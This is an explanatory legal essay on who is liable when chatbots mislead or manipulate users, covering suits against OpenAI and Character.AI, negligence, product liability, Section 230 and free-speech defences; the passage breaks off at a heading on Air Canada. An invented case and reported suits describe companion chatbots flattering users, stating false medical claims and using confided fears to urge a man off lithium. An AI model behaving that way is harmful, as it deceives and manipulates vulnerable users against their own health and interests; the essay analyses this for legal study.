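# Legal responsibility for harm caused by chatbots that manipulate or mislead their users

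## Who might be liable, and for what

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, which a company has trained on a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of almost anything a person types. People use chatbots for homework, computer code, medical advice, company and comfort. Some have come to serious harm after the more intimate conversations, and they or their families have sued. *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026) reports at least ten known suits by the end of 2025 against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. The suits involved six adults and four minors, and seven of these ten people had died by suicide.

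Almost all of this litigation falls under tort law, the part of civil law that makes one party pay for harm it has wrongly caused another. The injured person, or the family of someone who has died, sues as the plaintiff and usually asks for money. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, and the penalty can be prison. Judges developed most of tort law in cases about careless drivers, faulty machines and false statements. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of harm from companion apps, treats it as still unclear which branch of tort law governs these apps. Plaintiffs therefore rely on several branches at once.

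### How a chatbot becomes personal

A language model on its own retains nothing about the people who use it, but users interact with a larger piece of software. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as a model inside an application that also has prompts, memory components, external tools and a user interface. Personalisation, which means adapting replies to one user, happens largely in those added parts.

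Memory is the simplest of them. The application stores facts from earlier conversations and adds the relevant ones to the text the model receives before it answers a new message. If a user mentioned a fear of needles in March, a reply in June can take account of it, although the model itself has not changed. A persona works similarly. Somebody writes instructions, which the user may never see, and the application sends them to the model with each message so that the model answers as, say, a devoted girlfriend or a gruff sergeant.

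Training on user feedback has a deeper effect because it changes the model itself. People rate replies or pick the better of two, and the company adjusts the model to make replies like the preferred ones more likely. People tend to favour agreement and praise, so a model trained heavily on their approval can become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with and flatter users at the expense of the truth or their interests. If the chatbot also has memory, it can draw on what it has stored about a user to agree with that person's particular views.

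Both legislators and plaintiffs' lawyers have focused on these features. New York's statute on AI companions covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Its definition includes retaining information from earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's emotions, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. In a suit over a student's fatal overdose, the family's complaint lists five design features of OpenAI's model GPT-4o, starting with persistent memory, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son*. The plaintiffs object to the combination of features. Memory is not harmful in itself, and it makes a chatbot safer when it recalls a user's penicillin allergy. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2026* describes seven suits, filed in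 November 2025, in which the law center and its partners allege that OpenAI engineered GPT-4o to maximise engagement and released it despite internal warnings about sycophancy.

### An invented case, and what counts as manipulation

The following case and the companies in it are invented. A 34-year-old man has bipolar disorder, an illness with periods of depression and mania, and has been well for two years on lithium. He pays for a companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend or partner in a continuing relationship. Its advertising promises "a friend who looks after you". The replies come from a model that the app company did not train and pays a larger firm to use. Another user created the character he talks to and wrote its instructions, which make it adoring and always on his side.

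In the spring he confides that he is afraid lithium has flattened his personality and is ruining his kidneys. The app stores both fears. In the summer he mentions that he needs a new prescription, and the chatbot brings them up. It falsely tells him that people who have been well for two years no longer need lithium, and adds that his doctor likes him dull. When he wavers, it writes that the man it fell in love with would have the courage to stop. He stops taking the tablets, and three weeks later he is in hospital with mania.

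In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

The chatbot in the invented case both misled and manipulated the man, and these are different from persuading him. Misleading someone means causing a false belief, as the claim about two years did. Persuading someone means offering reasons they can weigh. Lithium can affect the kidneys, and a reply that mentioned this and suggested asking the doctor for a blood test would have been ordinary, useful persuasion. Manipulation bypasses a person's judgement instead of giving reasons, for example by exploiting a weakness or hiding its aim. The line about courage fits that definition because it contains no information about lithium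 and relies on his attachment and on a fear he had confided months before. A single message can both mislead and manipulate, and a true statement can manipulate if its timing exploits a weakness. This definition leaves open whether manipulation must be intended, which philosophers dispute.

Manipulation is rarely a legal claim in its own right. The closest claim may be undue influence, in which one party dominates another enough to override their free will. Joe Simpson, the forensic psychiatrist who raises the idea in the discussion with Frances and colleagues, doubts that it will help plaintiffs much, because the influencer must gain something from the other party's decision. In the invented man's case, the app company profits from his subscription but gains nothing when he stops taking lithium. His lawyers would have to recast the manipulation as a careless or defective design, a missing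 warning, a false statement or a deceptive business practice.

### The chain of possible defendants

The developer is the firm that trains a model, and the deployer is the one that offers it to the public in a product. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. In the invented case they are different companies, and the deployer is easier to hold liable because it chose to store information about the man's fears, provided the tools for building the adoring character, wrote the advertising and charged him.

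The developer of the model is in a similar position to a component supplier. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), an official jury instruction on missing warnings, list the factors that matter when someone sues such a supplier: whether the component is inherently dangerous, whether the buyer altered it significantly, whether the supplier helped design the finished product, and whether the finished product's maker could have discovered and disclosed the hazard. A general-purpose model seems similar to the chains and valves whose suppliers courts have protected, but less so if the developer knew that its model flattered distressed users or if its engineers helped build the companion app.

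Lawyers and campaigners disagree about who should bear most of the liability. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group whose statements do not bind the courts, concluded in July 2026 that liability for foreseeable harm is more likely to fall on careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications than on developers of general-purpose models, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposes nearly the reverse in its *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026). Its draft treats the developer of a frontier model as the manufacturer unless a third party has substantially and unforeseeably altered the model, and it voids contracts that shift the developer's liability to other businesses. It would also allow joint and several liability, under which a plaintiff can collect the whole sum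 from any one of the responsible firms and leave them to settle their shares. A bill in the Missouri Senate would instead hold the owner or user who directed the AI system responsible first, and developers only for negligence or defects. In the invented case, the developer's best argument is that it never held the information the man confided, though its own training of the model may have produced the flattery, which is the weakest part of its defence.

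The user who created the character is also a possible defendant, but an unpromising one. That person wrote a few paragraphs for strangers to enjoy, could not see the man's conversations, and probably could not pay damages.

Many complaints name founders and chief executives. The *Amended Complaint* (2025) from the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal group that represents several plaintiffs, names three OpenAI companies and also Sam Altman, the chief executive, as an individual. The plaintiff is Jacob Lee Irwin, a cybersecurity professional. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) reports that the family in the epilepsy case sued Altman too. A company is a separate person in law, so an executive is not liable for its wrongs just for holding the office. The plaintiff has to connect the executive to the wrong itself. For this reason, the Tech Justice Law Project alleges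 in another case that Altman personally joined in rushing GPT-4o to market without meaningful safety testing.

The same separation protects investors, who normally risk only the money they put in. An investor or a supplier of cloud computing becomes a realistic defendant when it did more than provide money or computing power, for example by contributing a component, helping to design the product or knowingly assisting a wrong.

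Users who sue may themselves be partly to blame for the harm, and the user agreement may have weakened their legal position. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* points out that people accept this agreement before they reach the chatbot, and that tort law offers them less for purely financial losses when such a contract partly defines their rights.

### Why nobody can sue the chatbot

In 2017 a Massachusetts court convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter for encouraging a friend's suicide. The psychiatrist Joe Pierre recalls the case in the discussion with Frances and Simpson because the court treated words as close to a weapon. If a chatbot had produced the same messages, there would have been no such person to convict. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) includes a remark about the student's overdose: "If ChatGPT had been a person,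 it would be behind bars today."

Legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that AI systems count as objects wherever the law has settled the question. Companies are subjects even though they are not human, because legislatures have made them so and they can own property and pay a judgment. When an object causes damage, a subject is normally responsible, as a dog's owner is when the dog bites someone. This is also true of old cases named after objects. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, for example, the court was deciding who had a right to the wine. Alexander and colleagues expect this scheme to come under strain as AI systems grow more autonomous, but think it may be able to handle today's liability cases.

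Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, according to Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Rost criticises these laws for permanently settling a scientific question, but shares the worry of many of their sponsors that a company might shift the blame onto its software.

California addressed that worry without taking a view on what AI is. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. The sponsor's announcement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), cites cases of AI coaxing children into self-harm. The statute removes one defense but creates no new liability. A defendant can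 still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others, so in the invented case the app company and the model company could still blame each other.

Employers are liable for their employees' wrongs under a doctrine called vicarious liability. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that, under English law, the doctrine does not cover AI tools because they are not people. On that view, a plaintiff has to show that the company itself did something wrong or that something was wrong with the product.

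### What the plaintiff must prove

People and companies can be liable for **negligence** if they fail to take reasonable care towards someone they owe a duty of care. In California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are, the state Judicial Council's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024) requires jurors to find that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff suffered harm, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it. The judge decides beforehand whether the defendant owed a duty of care. Everyone generally does, and courts make exceptions only where public policy clearly supports them. Jurors then compare the defendant with a reasonably prudent person in the same circumstances. The man's lawyers would argue that a prudent app company tests how its characters talk about psychiatric drugs before letting them use stored information about users' fears.

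The hardest part is linking the carelessness to the man's hospital stay. Proximate cause requires that harm follow closely and foreseeably enough from the defendant's conduct. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, considers this a problem because no developer can predict which false statement a model will produce in reply to a new message. The paper also records a reply from the legal scholar Anat Lior, who argues that courts should judge foreseeability at a more general level, since this class of failure is foreseeable even if each instance is not. When California judges decide whether a defendant owed a duty, they already ask whether a category of careless conduct is likely enough to lead to the kind of harm in question. Jurors, however, must consider the particular conduct and injury. Lior's argument would probably satisfy the judge on duty, but the man would still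 have to persuade the jury that his own injury was foreseeable.

Frances and colleagues expect companies to argue that heavy chatbot use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently. The app company could say that the man's mania began before he stopped the lithium and caused both the long conversations and his decision to stop. It could add that many people with bipolar disorder stop taking their medication without a chatbot's influence. The dated records of the conversations would be the best evidence either way.

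If the jury finds for the man, it may still find that he was careless. The defendant must prove this under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026). On the verdict form, *CACI No. VF-401. Negligence*, jurors divide responsibility into percentages totalling 100. If his damages were $400,000 and he were 25% responsible, he would receive $300,000. Manipulation complicates this division because the chatbot bypassed the judgement he allegedly failed to use.

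**Strict product liability** makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the standard American definition, from a summary of the law called the Restatement: a product may be defective in its manufacture, in its design, or because it lacks adequate instructions or warnings. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one item, such as a cracked bottle, and rarely applies to software that is the same for every customer. The man would allege a design defect, a fault in the whole product line. He could prove it by showing that the app was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product, which companies dispute.

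Misuse is a limited defence. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) covers products that people use or misuse in any reasonably foreseeable way, and misuse defeats the claim altogether only if it was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the injury. It is foreseeable that someone who confides in a companion chatbot every night will eventually mention his pills.

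To win a claim for failure to warn, the man must also prove that the risk was known, or knowable from generally accepted science, when the defendant supplied the product, that ordinary consumers would not have recognised it, and that the missing warning was a substantial factor in the harm. The Judicial Council of California notes that the law holds a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field, so ignorance of published research on sycophancy would not excuse the app company. The man still loses if a proper warning would have changed nothing. A line at sign-up reading "not medical advice" might well have had no effect, but a notice that the character tends to agree with its user, and may repeat his own fears back to him, could have been more useful.

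To prove **negligent misrepresentation**, a plaintiff must show that the defendant stated something false as fact, without reasonable grounds for believing it and intending the plaintiff to rely on it, and that the plaintiff reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1903. Negligent Misrepresentation* (2025) excludes opinions, predictions and implied assertions. The claim therefore covers the factual statement that misled the man, "People who have been well for two years no longer need lithium," but not most of what manipulated him, such as the remark about courage.

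It is also unclear whether the statement counts as the company's. Slaughter and May report an English view that a business is probably responsible for what a chatbot says if it presents the chatbot as speaking on its behalf, but probably not if it merely passes on what it labels as AI output. A fictional girlfriend does not obviously speak for the company that hosts her, and the defence would argue that relying on her for medical advice was unreasonable. The claimant could reply that the company advertised a friend who looks after you.

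**Consumer protection law** forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and here the advertising matters most. The Tech Justice Law Project's cases often include a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices. A private plaintiff under that statute must have lost money or property, and can recover the money or obtain an order to stop the practice, but cannot recover damages for a hospital stay. The man could therefore recover only his subscription fees. The state can use consumer protection law more effectively because it can seek penalties without proving any one person's injury as a tort plaintiff must. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury's verdict against the social media company Meta led to a $375 million penalty under such a law.

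### From complaint to verdict

An American civil case begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's factual allegations and legal claims. The defendant usually responds first with a motion to dismiss, which argues that the alleged facts, even if true, give no legal claim. In California's state courts, the counterpart is a demurrer. At this stage, the judge hears no witnesses and assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. In one California case, brought by a patient against Mentor, a maker of medical implants, the appeal court said she would ultimately have to prove that proper reports of earlier injuries would have reached her doctors in time, but at the opening stage needed only to allege the causal connection.

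Most court decisions on chatbots so far come from this early stage, and it is easy to read too much into them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that the judge in the first Character.AI suit allowed most of the family's claims to proceed. The family could then try to prove those claims, but the judge had not found that the chatbot caused the death. One trial judge's view of the law also does not bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive.

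A case that is not dismissed early moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. This can be the most valuable stage for a plaintiff, because the company holds the test results, internal warnings and conversation logs. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. If no such ruling ends the case, it goes to trial, where the plaintiff must show that each element of a claim is more likely true than not. The loser can appeal.

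If the invented man defeated a motion to dismiss, the ruling might establish that an app company can owe a duty to a user like him. He would still have to prove at trial that a careful company would have caught the messages about lithium, and that he would have kept taking it without them, but most civil cases settle before then.

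## Free speech and Section 230 as defences for generated text

A company that wants a chatbot suit dismissed can dispute duty, defect and causation, as any manufacturer could. Because a chatbot delivers words, the company may have two further defences. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech against the government, including the courts. A judge who orders damages for protected speech uses state power against it, even when both parties are private. Section 230, a federal statute of 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. Where either defence applies, it can end a suit before the company has to hand over any documents.

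### Harmful books and games

In 1988 two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both fell critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, saying the book misdescribed the deadliest species. They lost on every claim in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states.

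The judges held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though its paper and print may be. They feared that strict liability would make authors avoid writing about anything that might get a reader hurt. The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes. The publisher also did not have to print a warning, because it could not know what to warn about without checking the book.

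Parts of the same opinion help plaintiffs suing chatbot companies. Earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the Ninth Circuit accepted this, comparing a chart to a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. On that reasoning, an app that miscalculates a dose of lithium resembles the chart, while an app that discusses the drug's merits is more like the encyclopedia. The publisher had also neither written nor edited the book. It had bought finished copies from a British firm, so the court did not have to decide what the authors owed their readers. A company whose own model composes the advice is much closer to an author than this publisher was.

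Suits over games failed for somewhat different reasons. Andrea Wilson's thirteen-year-old son died in 1997 when a friend stabbed him in the chest. She alleged that the friend was addicted to the fighting game Mortal Kombat and believed he was one of its characters, who kills in the same way. Judge Janet Bond Arterton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut dismissed the whole case, *Wilson v. Midway Games*, in March 2002. She separated earlier decisions about people who had followed faulty instructions, like the mushroom pickers, from those about people whom a game or film had allegedly inspired or "brainwashed". She placed Wilson's claim in the second group, where courts had consistently refused to call the material a product.

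Wilson's best argument was that an interactive game differs from a film because the player takes part. Arterton replied that interactivity made the game more expressive, which strengthened its claim to protection. That left the test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that the state may punish advocacy only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to do so. Nobody alleged that the game's maker had wanted players to stab someone. The emotional-distress claims failed only on constitutional grounds. Arterton declined to dismiss them for lack of duty or causation because the complaint included so many allegations about foreseeability.

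In *James v. Meow Media*, decided that August, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati relied mainly on ordinary tort law. A fourteen-year-old had shot dead three fellow students in Paducah, Kentucky, and their parents sued companies behind games, a film and websites. The suit alleged that the games had trained him to shoot without teaching him restraint, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Dismissal of video game lawsuit upheld on appeal* (2002). The judges held that the companies had no duty to foresee such an idiosyncratic reaction, and that ideas and images in a game are not products. The constitutional question plainly influenced them, though they did not formally decide it. They worried, among other things, that a jury weighing negligence cannot take account of the value of the speech.

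Both kinds of case are relevant to a chatbot that misleads and manipulates. In the invented case, the false statement about lithium is faulty instruction, and the appeal to the man's courage is closer to the alleged brainwashing. But the game makers sold the same work to millions of people and knew nothing about any one of them, whereas a companion chatbot composes its reply for one person, sometimes with that person's diagnosis in its memory. It is harder to call a reaction idiosyncratic when the product has a record of the trait behind it. This seems the best reason not to extend the old cases to personalised chatbots, though it is a stronger argument against the finding of no duty than against the First Amendment defence.

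Courts sometimes ruled against speakers. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station had offered prizes to listeners who found a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing after the car forced another driver off the road and killed him, and the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit to proceed against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended murderers to use the book. Both defendants had done more than spread ideas, since the station had urged particular people to take part in a race and the publisher had accepted that it meant to help criminals.

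### What Section 230 requires

Congress passed Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York ruling that treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Under that ruling, a service that moderated nothing would have been safer, and the statute removed this disincentive to moderate. It also overrides inconsistent state law, so it can defeat most tort claims and many consumer protection claims. Its exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

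Courts usually break the Section 230 defence into three elements, all of which the defendant must meet. One is that the defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", a term that covers nearly any website or app that gives many users access to a server. A chatbot app should easily qualify.

For Section 230 to apply, the claim must also treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information. Whatever the claim is called, judges ask what the defendant would have had to do to avoid liability. If it would have had to monitor, edit or remove what users posted, the claim treats it as a publisher. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had posted Kenneth Zeran's telephone number in fake advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran sued AOL for negligence, saying it had taken too long to remove the advertisements, but the court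 held that Section 230 barred the claim.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is an example of a claim that falls outside this element. Three young men died when their car left the road at more than 110 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. The parents of two of the men alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour, and that Snap knew this. The Ninth Circuit revived their suit because they were suing Snap as the designer of a product, and Snap could have designed it more safely without changing anything its users posted. Snap had also made the filter itself.

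Plaintiffs have since relied on this decision with mixed results. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the family of a teenager who died by suicide sued an anonymous messaging app over harassment he had received there. The Ninth Circuit barred their product liability claims because they were in substance complaints about other users' messages. It allowed the misrepresentation claims because the app had promised to unmask and ban harassers and allegedly had not done so. The man in the invented case could make a similar argument about "a friend who looks after you", regardless of who provided the rest of the text.

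The last element matters most for chatbots. The information must come from "another information content provider", and the statute defines an information content provider as any person or entity responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Several parties can be responsible for the same content, so a service that helps to create it loses the immunity. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit applied this rule to Roommates.com, which required people seeking housing to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then matched them on the answers. The court denied the site immunity for those questions because it had contributed materially to the alleged discrimination, but held it immune for what users wrote in an open comment box.

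### Whether a model's text comes from someone else

In February 2023, the Supreme Court heard arguments in *Gonzalez v. Google* about whether Section 230 covered YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that artificial intelligence now generates poetry and polemics. He suggested that such content "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting", words taken from the statute's list of what covered software may do to content, and would not be protected. The remark did not settle the matter, although people often cite it as though it did. Gorsuch made it as an assumption on the way to a question about recommendations, and the Court later disposed of the case without interpreting Section 230.

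The case for protection starts from the fact that a model learned its patterns from other people's text and writes only when a user asks it to. If a user asks for a defamatory poem about a neighbour, the user has supplied both the target and the accusation. The statutory list also includes organising, reorganising and translating content, which is much of what people ask chatbots to do. Courts have also protected automated editing. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result ran together text from two court cases, so a man's name appeared next to the words "indecency with a child". The federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that Google was immune because shortening and displaying other people's text did not make the text Google's own.

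However, a model normally generates new text rather than shortening an existing document. It can tell a user that people who have been well for two years no longer need lithium, even if no website contains that claim. The company chose the training text, adjusted the model to make some replies more likely than others, and often gave it standing instructions. The statute's test of responsibility "in whole or in part" for creating content is a low threshold, and if nobody had made a false statement before, it is hard to see who else created it. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, both said in 2023 that they did not think it covered generative AI. Courts give little weight to what legislators say about their own statute decades later, but the text supports them on this point.

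Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's operator probably depends on what the chatbot says. A chatbot that accurately quotes a medical website and links to it is acting much like a search engine, and its operator has a reasonable claim to immunity for errors in the quoted text. Immunity is more doubtful for a close summary. It does not seem to cover an invented fact, or a declaration of love followed by advice to stop taking medication.

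Section 230 is harder to apply when several companies share the work. The app company in the invented case could argue that the text came from the stranger who wrote the character's instructions and the firm that trained the model. The stranger's instructions made the character adoring but contained nothing about lithium. The argument about the model firm is better, because the statute refers to any "person or entity" and the model firm is a separate entity from the app company. But the app company's own memory feature stored the man's fears and fed them to the model, which looks like a material contribution to a reply that exploited them. The model firm could attribute the reply only to the man himself and the many people who wrote its training text.

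As of December 2026, no US court is known to have decided whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot generates. Defendants have given judges few chances to do so. Character Technologies left the statute out of its motion to dismiss the first suit against it. OpenAI reportedly listed it as a defence in November 2025, in its answer to a suit by a California family whose son had died, but a judge does not have to rule on a defence as soon as it is listed.

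Companies may hesitate to use both defences because they can conflict. To win under Section 230, a firm argues that the words are someone else's, but its most direct First Amendment argument is that they are its own expression. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old who died attempting a "blackout challenge", a federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own speech, Section 230 does not protect them. The following year, a federal appeals court in Richmond held Facebook immune for its recommendations, so the point remains contested. A chatbot company can avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' free speech rights instead, as Character Technologies did.

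### Whether the output is speech

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversation with characters on its app. In January 2025 the company moved to dismiss. According to *The Listener's First Amendment*, an essay on the case, the company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's output and that the precedents on books, films and games should also protect a language model.

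The right to receive speech has a solid basis in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), where the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans file a request before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not need to decide whether a foreign government had any. This reasoning helps a chatbot company because it makes the nature of the speaker less important. A user who asks a model to explain a tax law or criticise a president has an interest in the reply whether or not anyone meant it. The company must still show that it may assert its users' rights, and it is poorly placed to represent a user who has died and whose mother is suing it.

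Opponents answered that there was no speech to receive. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief that a model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose because the model generates it statistically from training data. It added that copyright law already denies protection to material no human created. *When Chatbots Talk*, by midwesterncitizen, recounts that Garcia's lawyers also cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983). In that case, a couple collected money from passers-by for performances by their talking cat, Blackie. The appeals court said that Blackie was not a person and had no right to free speech.

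The copyright comparison is weaker than it looks because the First Amendment protects bare facts, which copyright does not cover. Arterton's ruling quotes an appeals court's observation that even "dry information" has received protection. The speaker does not need a clear message either. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a Boston parade who had let in almost anyone, and noted that the Constitution also covers Jackson Pollock's paintings and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse. But Pollock and Carroll intended to make something, and the organisers chose whom to exclude. For a chatbot, that intention might come from the engineers who trained the model, the person who wrote the character or the user who wrote the prompt, but none of them chose the words of the reply or knew what they would be.

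Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. Barrett agreed, but wrote separately that the answer might depend on the technology used. If people write a rule against certain content and an algorithm applies it, the choice is still theirs. If the owners leave a large language model to decide what counts as hateful, it is less clear that a human being has made an expressive choice.

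Judge Anne Conway drew on that opinion when she ruled in May 2025. In her view, the company's comparisons with games and other media missed the point, since what mattered was how a chatbot resembled them. The defendants, she wrote, "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She therefore refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. But she also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the "speech" of the chatbots, according to a news report published by the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. (The rest of the order concerned product liability and the other defendants.)

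Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage". Many reports were wrong to present this as a ruling that the output is unprotected. A typical headline is Dataconomy's *Court rules AI chatbot speech is not protected by First Amendment* (2025). The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that "at this stage" appears in the heading of that part of the order. Bambauer, who teaches both free speech and tort law, also describes the ruling as provisional in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. The company had failed to persuade Conway on a motion, but it could have tried again with evidence about how the model works and what its designers meant it to express. TLPC had asked for roughly this, arguing that nobody could settle the question without a factual record.

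Goldman is unimpressed by the order's reasoning, but he also finds the company's position odd. He asks what the company's own role is under the First Amendment if it does not claim to be the publisher of the output. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argues more simply that characters which answer and question people in words are engaging in speech, and that the judge was mistaken.

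The fullest attack on the order came from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group. The company needed permission to appeal because, as FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged the court to grant permission. FIRE called the order's approach to speech narrow and dismissive and its reliance on Barrett misplaced. The second criticism has some merit. Barrett, writing only for herself, doubted whether software that removes other people's posts expresses anything by doing so, and that doubt does not easily extend to software that writes sentences for someone to read.

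FIRE also warned that early rulings on a new medium have outsized and lasting effects, and history gives this some support. The Supreme Court refused in 1915 to treat films as part of the press and did not change its mind until 1952. In 1983 the highest court of Massachusetts said it was "not prepared" to extend constitutional protection to video games, which it regarded as advanced pinball machines. The US Supreme Court extended it in 2011. Conway's words about chatbots were almost the same as the Massachusetts court's. But her order is a trial judge's ruling and has much less force than the 1915 and 1983 decisions did. The parties have since settled, and no appeals court has reviewed the order.

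FIRE and AEI make the stronger case that the First Amendment applies to chatbot output. If a model's output were never speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, and users would have no constitutional objection. The right to receive speech avoids that result without assuming that software has opinions. But First Amendment coverage does not by itself mean that companies should win the injury cases.

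### How much protection speech would give

If a court accepts that chatbot output is speech, it must still decide whether the First Amendment defeats the particular claim. People can recover damages for fraud and defamation, although both consist of speech. Even in the mushroom case, the Ninth Circuit noted that an allegation of fraud or intentional misrepresentation would have been stronger. When a Massachusetts court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had encouraged her friend's suicide, it rejected her free speech defence because her words were part of the crime.

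The *Brandenburg* test is a poor fit for companion chatbots. It covers incitement to imminent lawless action, and a person who stops taking lithium breaks no law. Read literally, the test would protect a chatbot's most manipulative encouragement to self-harm but allow punishment for some encouragement to vandalism. The Supreme Court developed it in a case about a speech at a Ku Klux Klan rally, where the danger was what the crowd might do to others. A private conversation with someone known to be ill is more like a doctor's or therapist's conversation with a patient, in which the law already regulates what the professional says, but no appeals court has yet adopted that comparison for chatbots.

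Plaintiffs try to avoid the problem by attacking design. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Garcia (2025) complained of memory "that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Age checks, limits on session length and alerts to parents are even easier targets, since a company could change them without altering any opinion the chatbot expresses. Even the judges in *James* accepted that some features of a game, such as how a player controls it, communicate very little. But Wilson also said her complaint was about technology, and Arterton found that it was really about the game's plot and characters. In *Lemmon*, the speed filter could tempt a driver without conveying any idea. A chatbot's memory, however, usually causes harm through the sentences it helps to produce, so a court may well treat a claim about memory as a claim about those sentences.

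The next rulings may come from suits over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of them, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In autumn 2026 the widow of a man killed there told a federal court that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Murder is lawless action, so the older tests fit this case better than the suicide cases. They also favour OpenAI, unless the widow can show something like the intent that the publisher of the killers' manual conceded, or persuade the judge that private answers to one person's questions do not deserve the legal protection a book gets. No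 ruling on the speech argument had been reported by early December 2026.

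## False answers and bad advice, 2023 to 2026

A chatbot can do harm when someone asks an ordinary question, gets a wrong answer and acts on it, even if the chatbot has no emotional influence over them. Decisions in such cases have so far depended mostly on whether the company took reasonable care over accuracy and whether anyone could reasonably have believed the answer. Free speech and Section 230 have played little part.

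### Air Canada's chatbot

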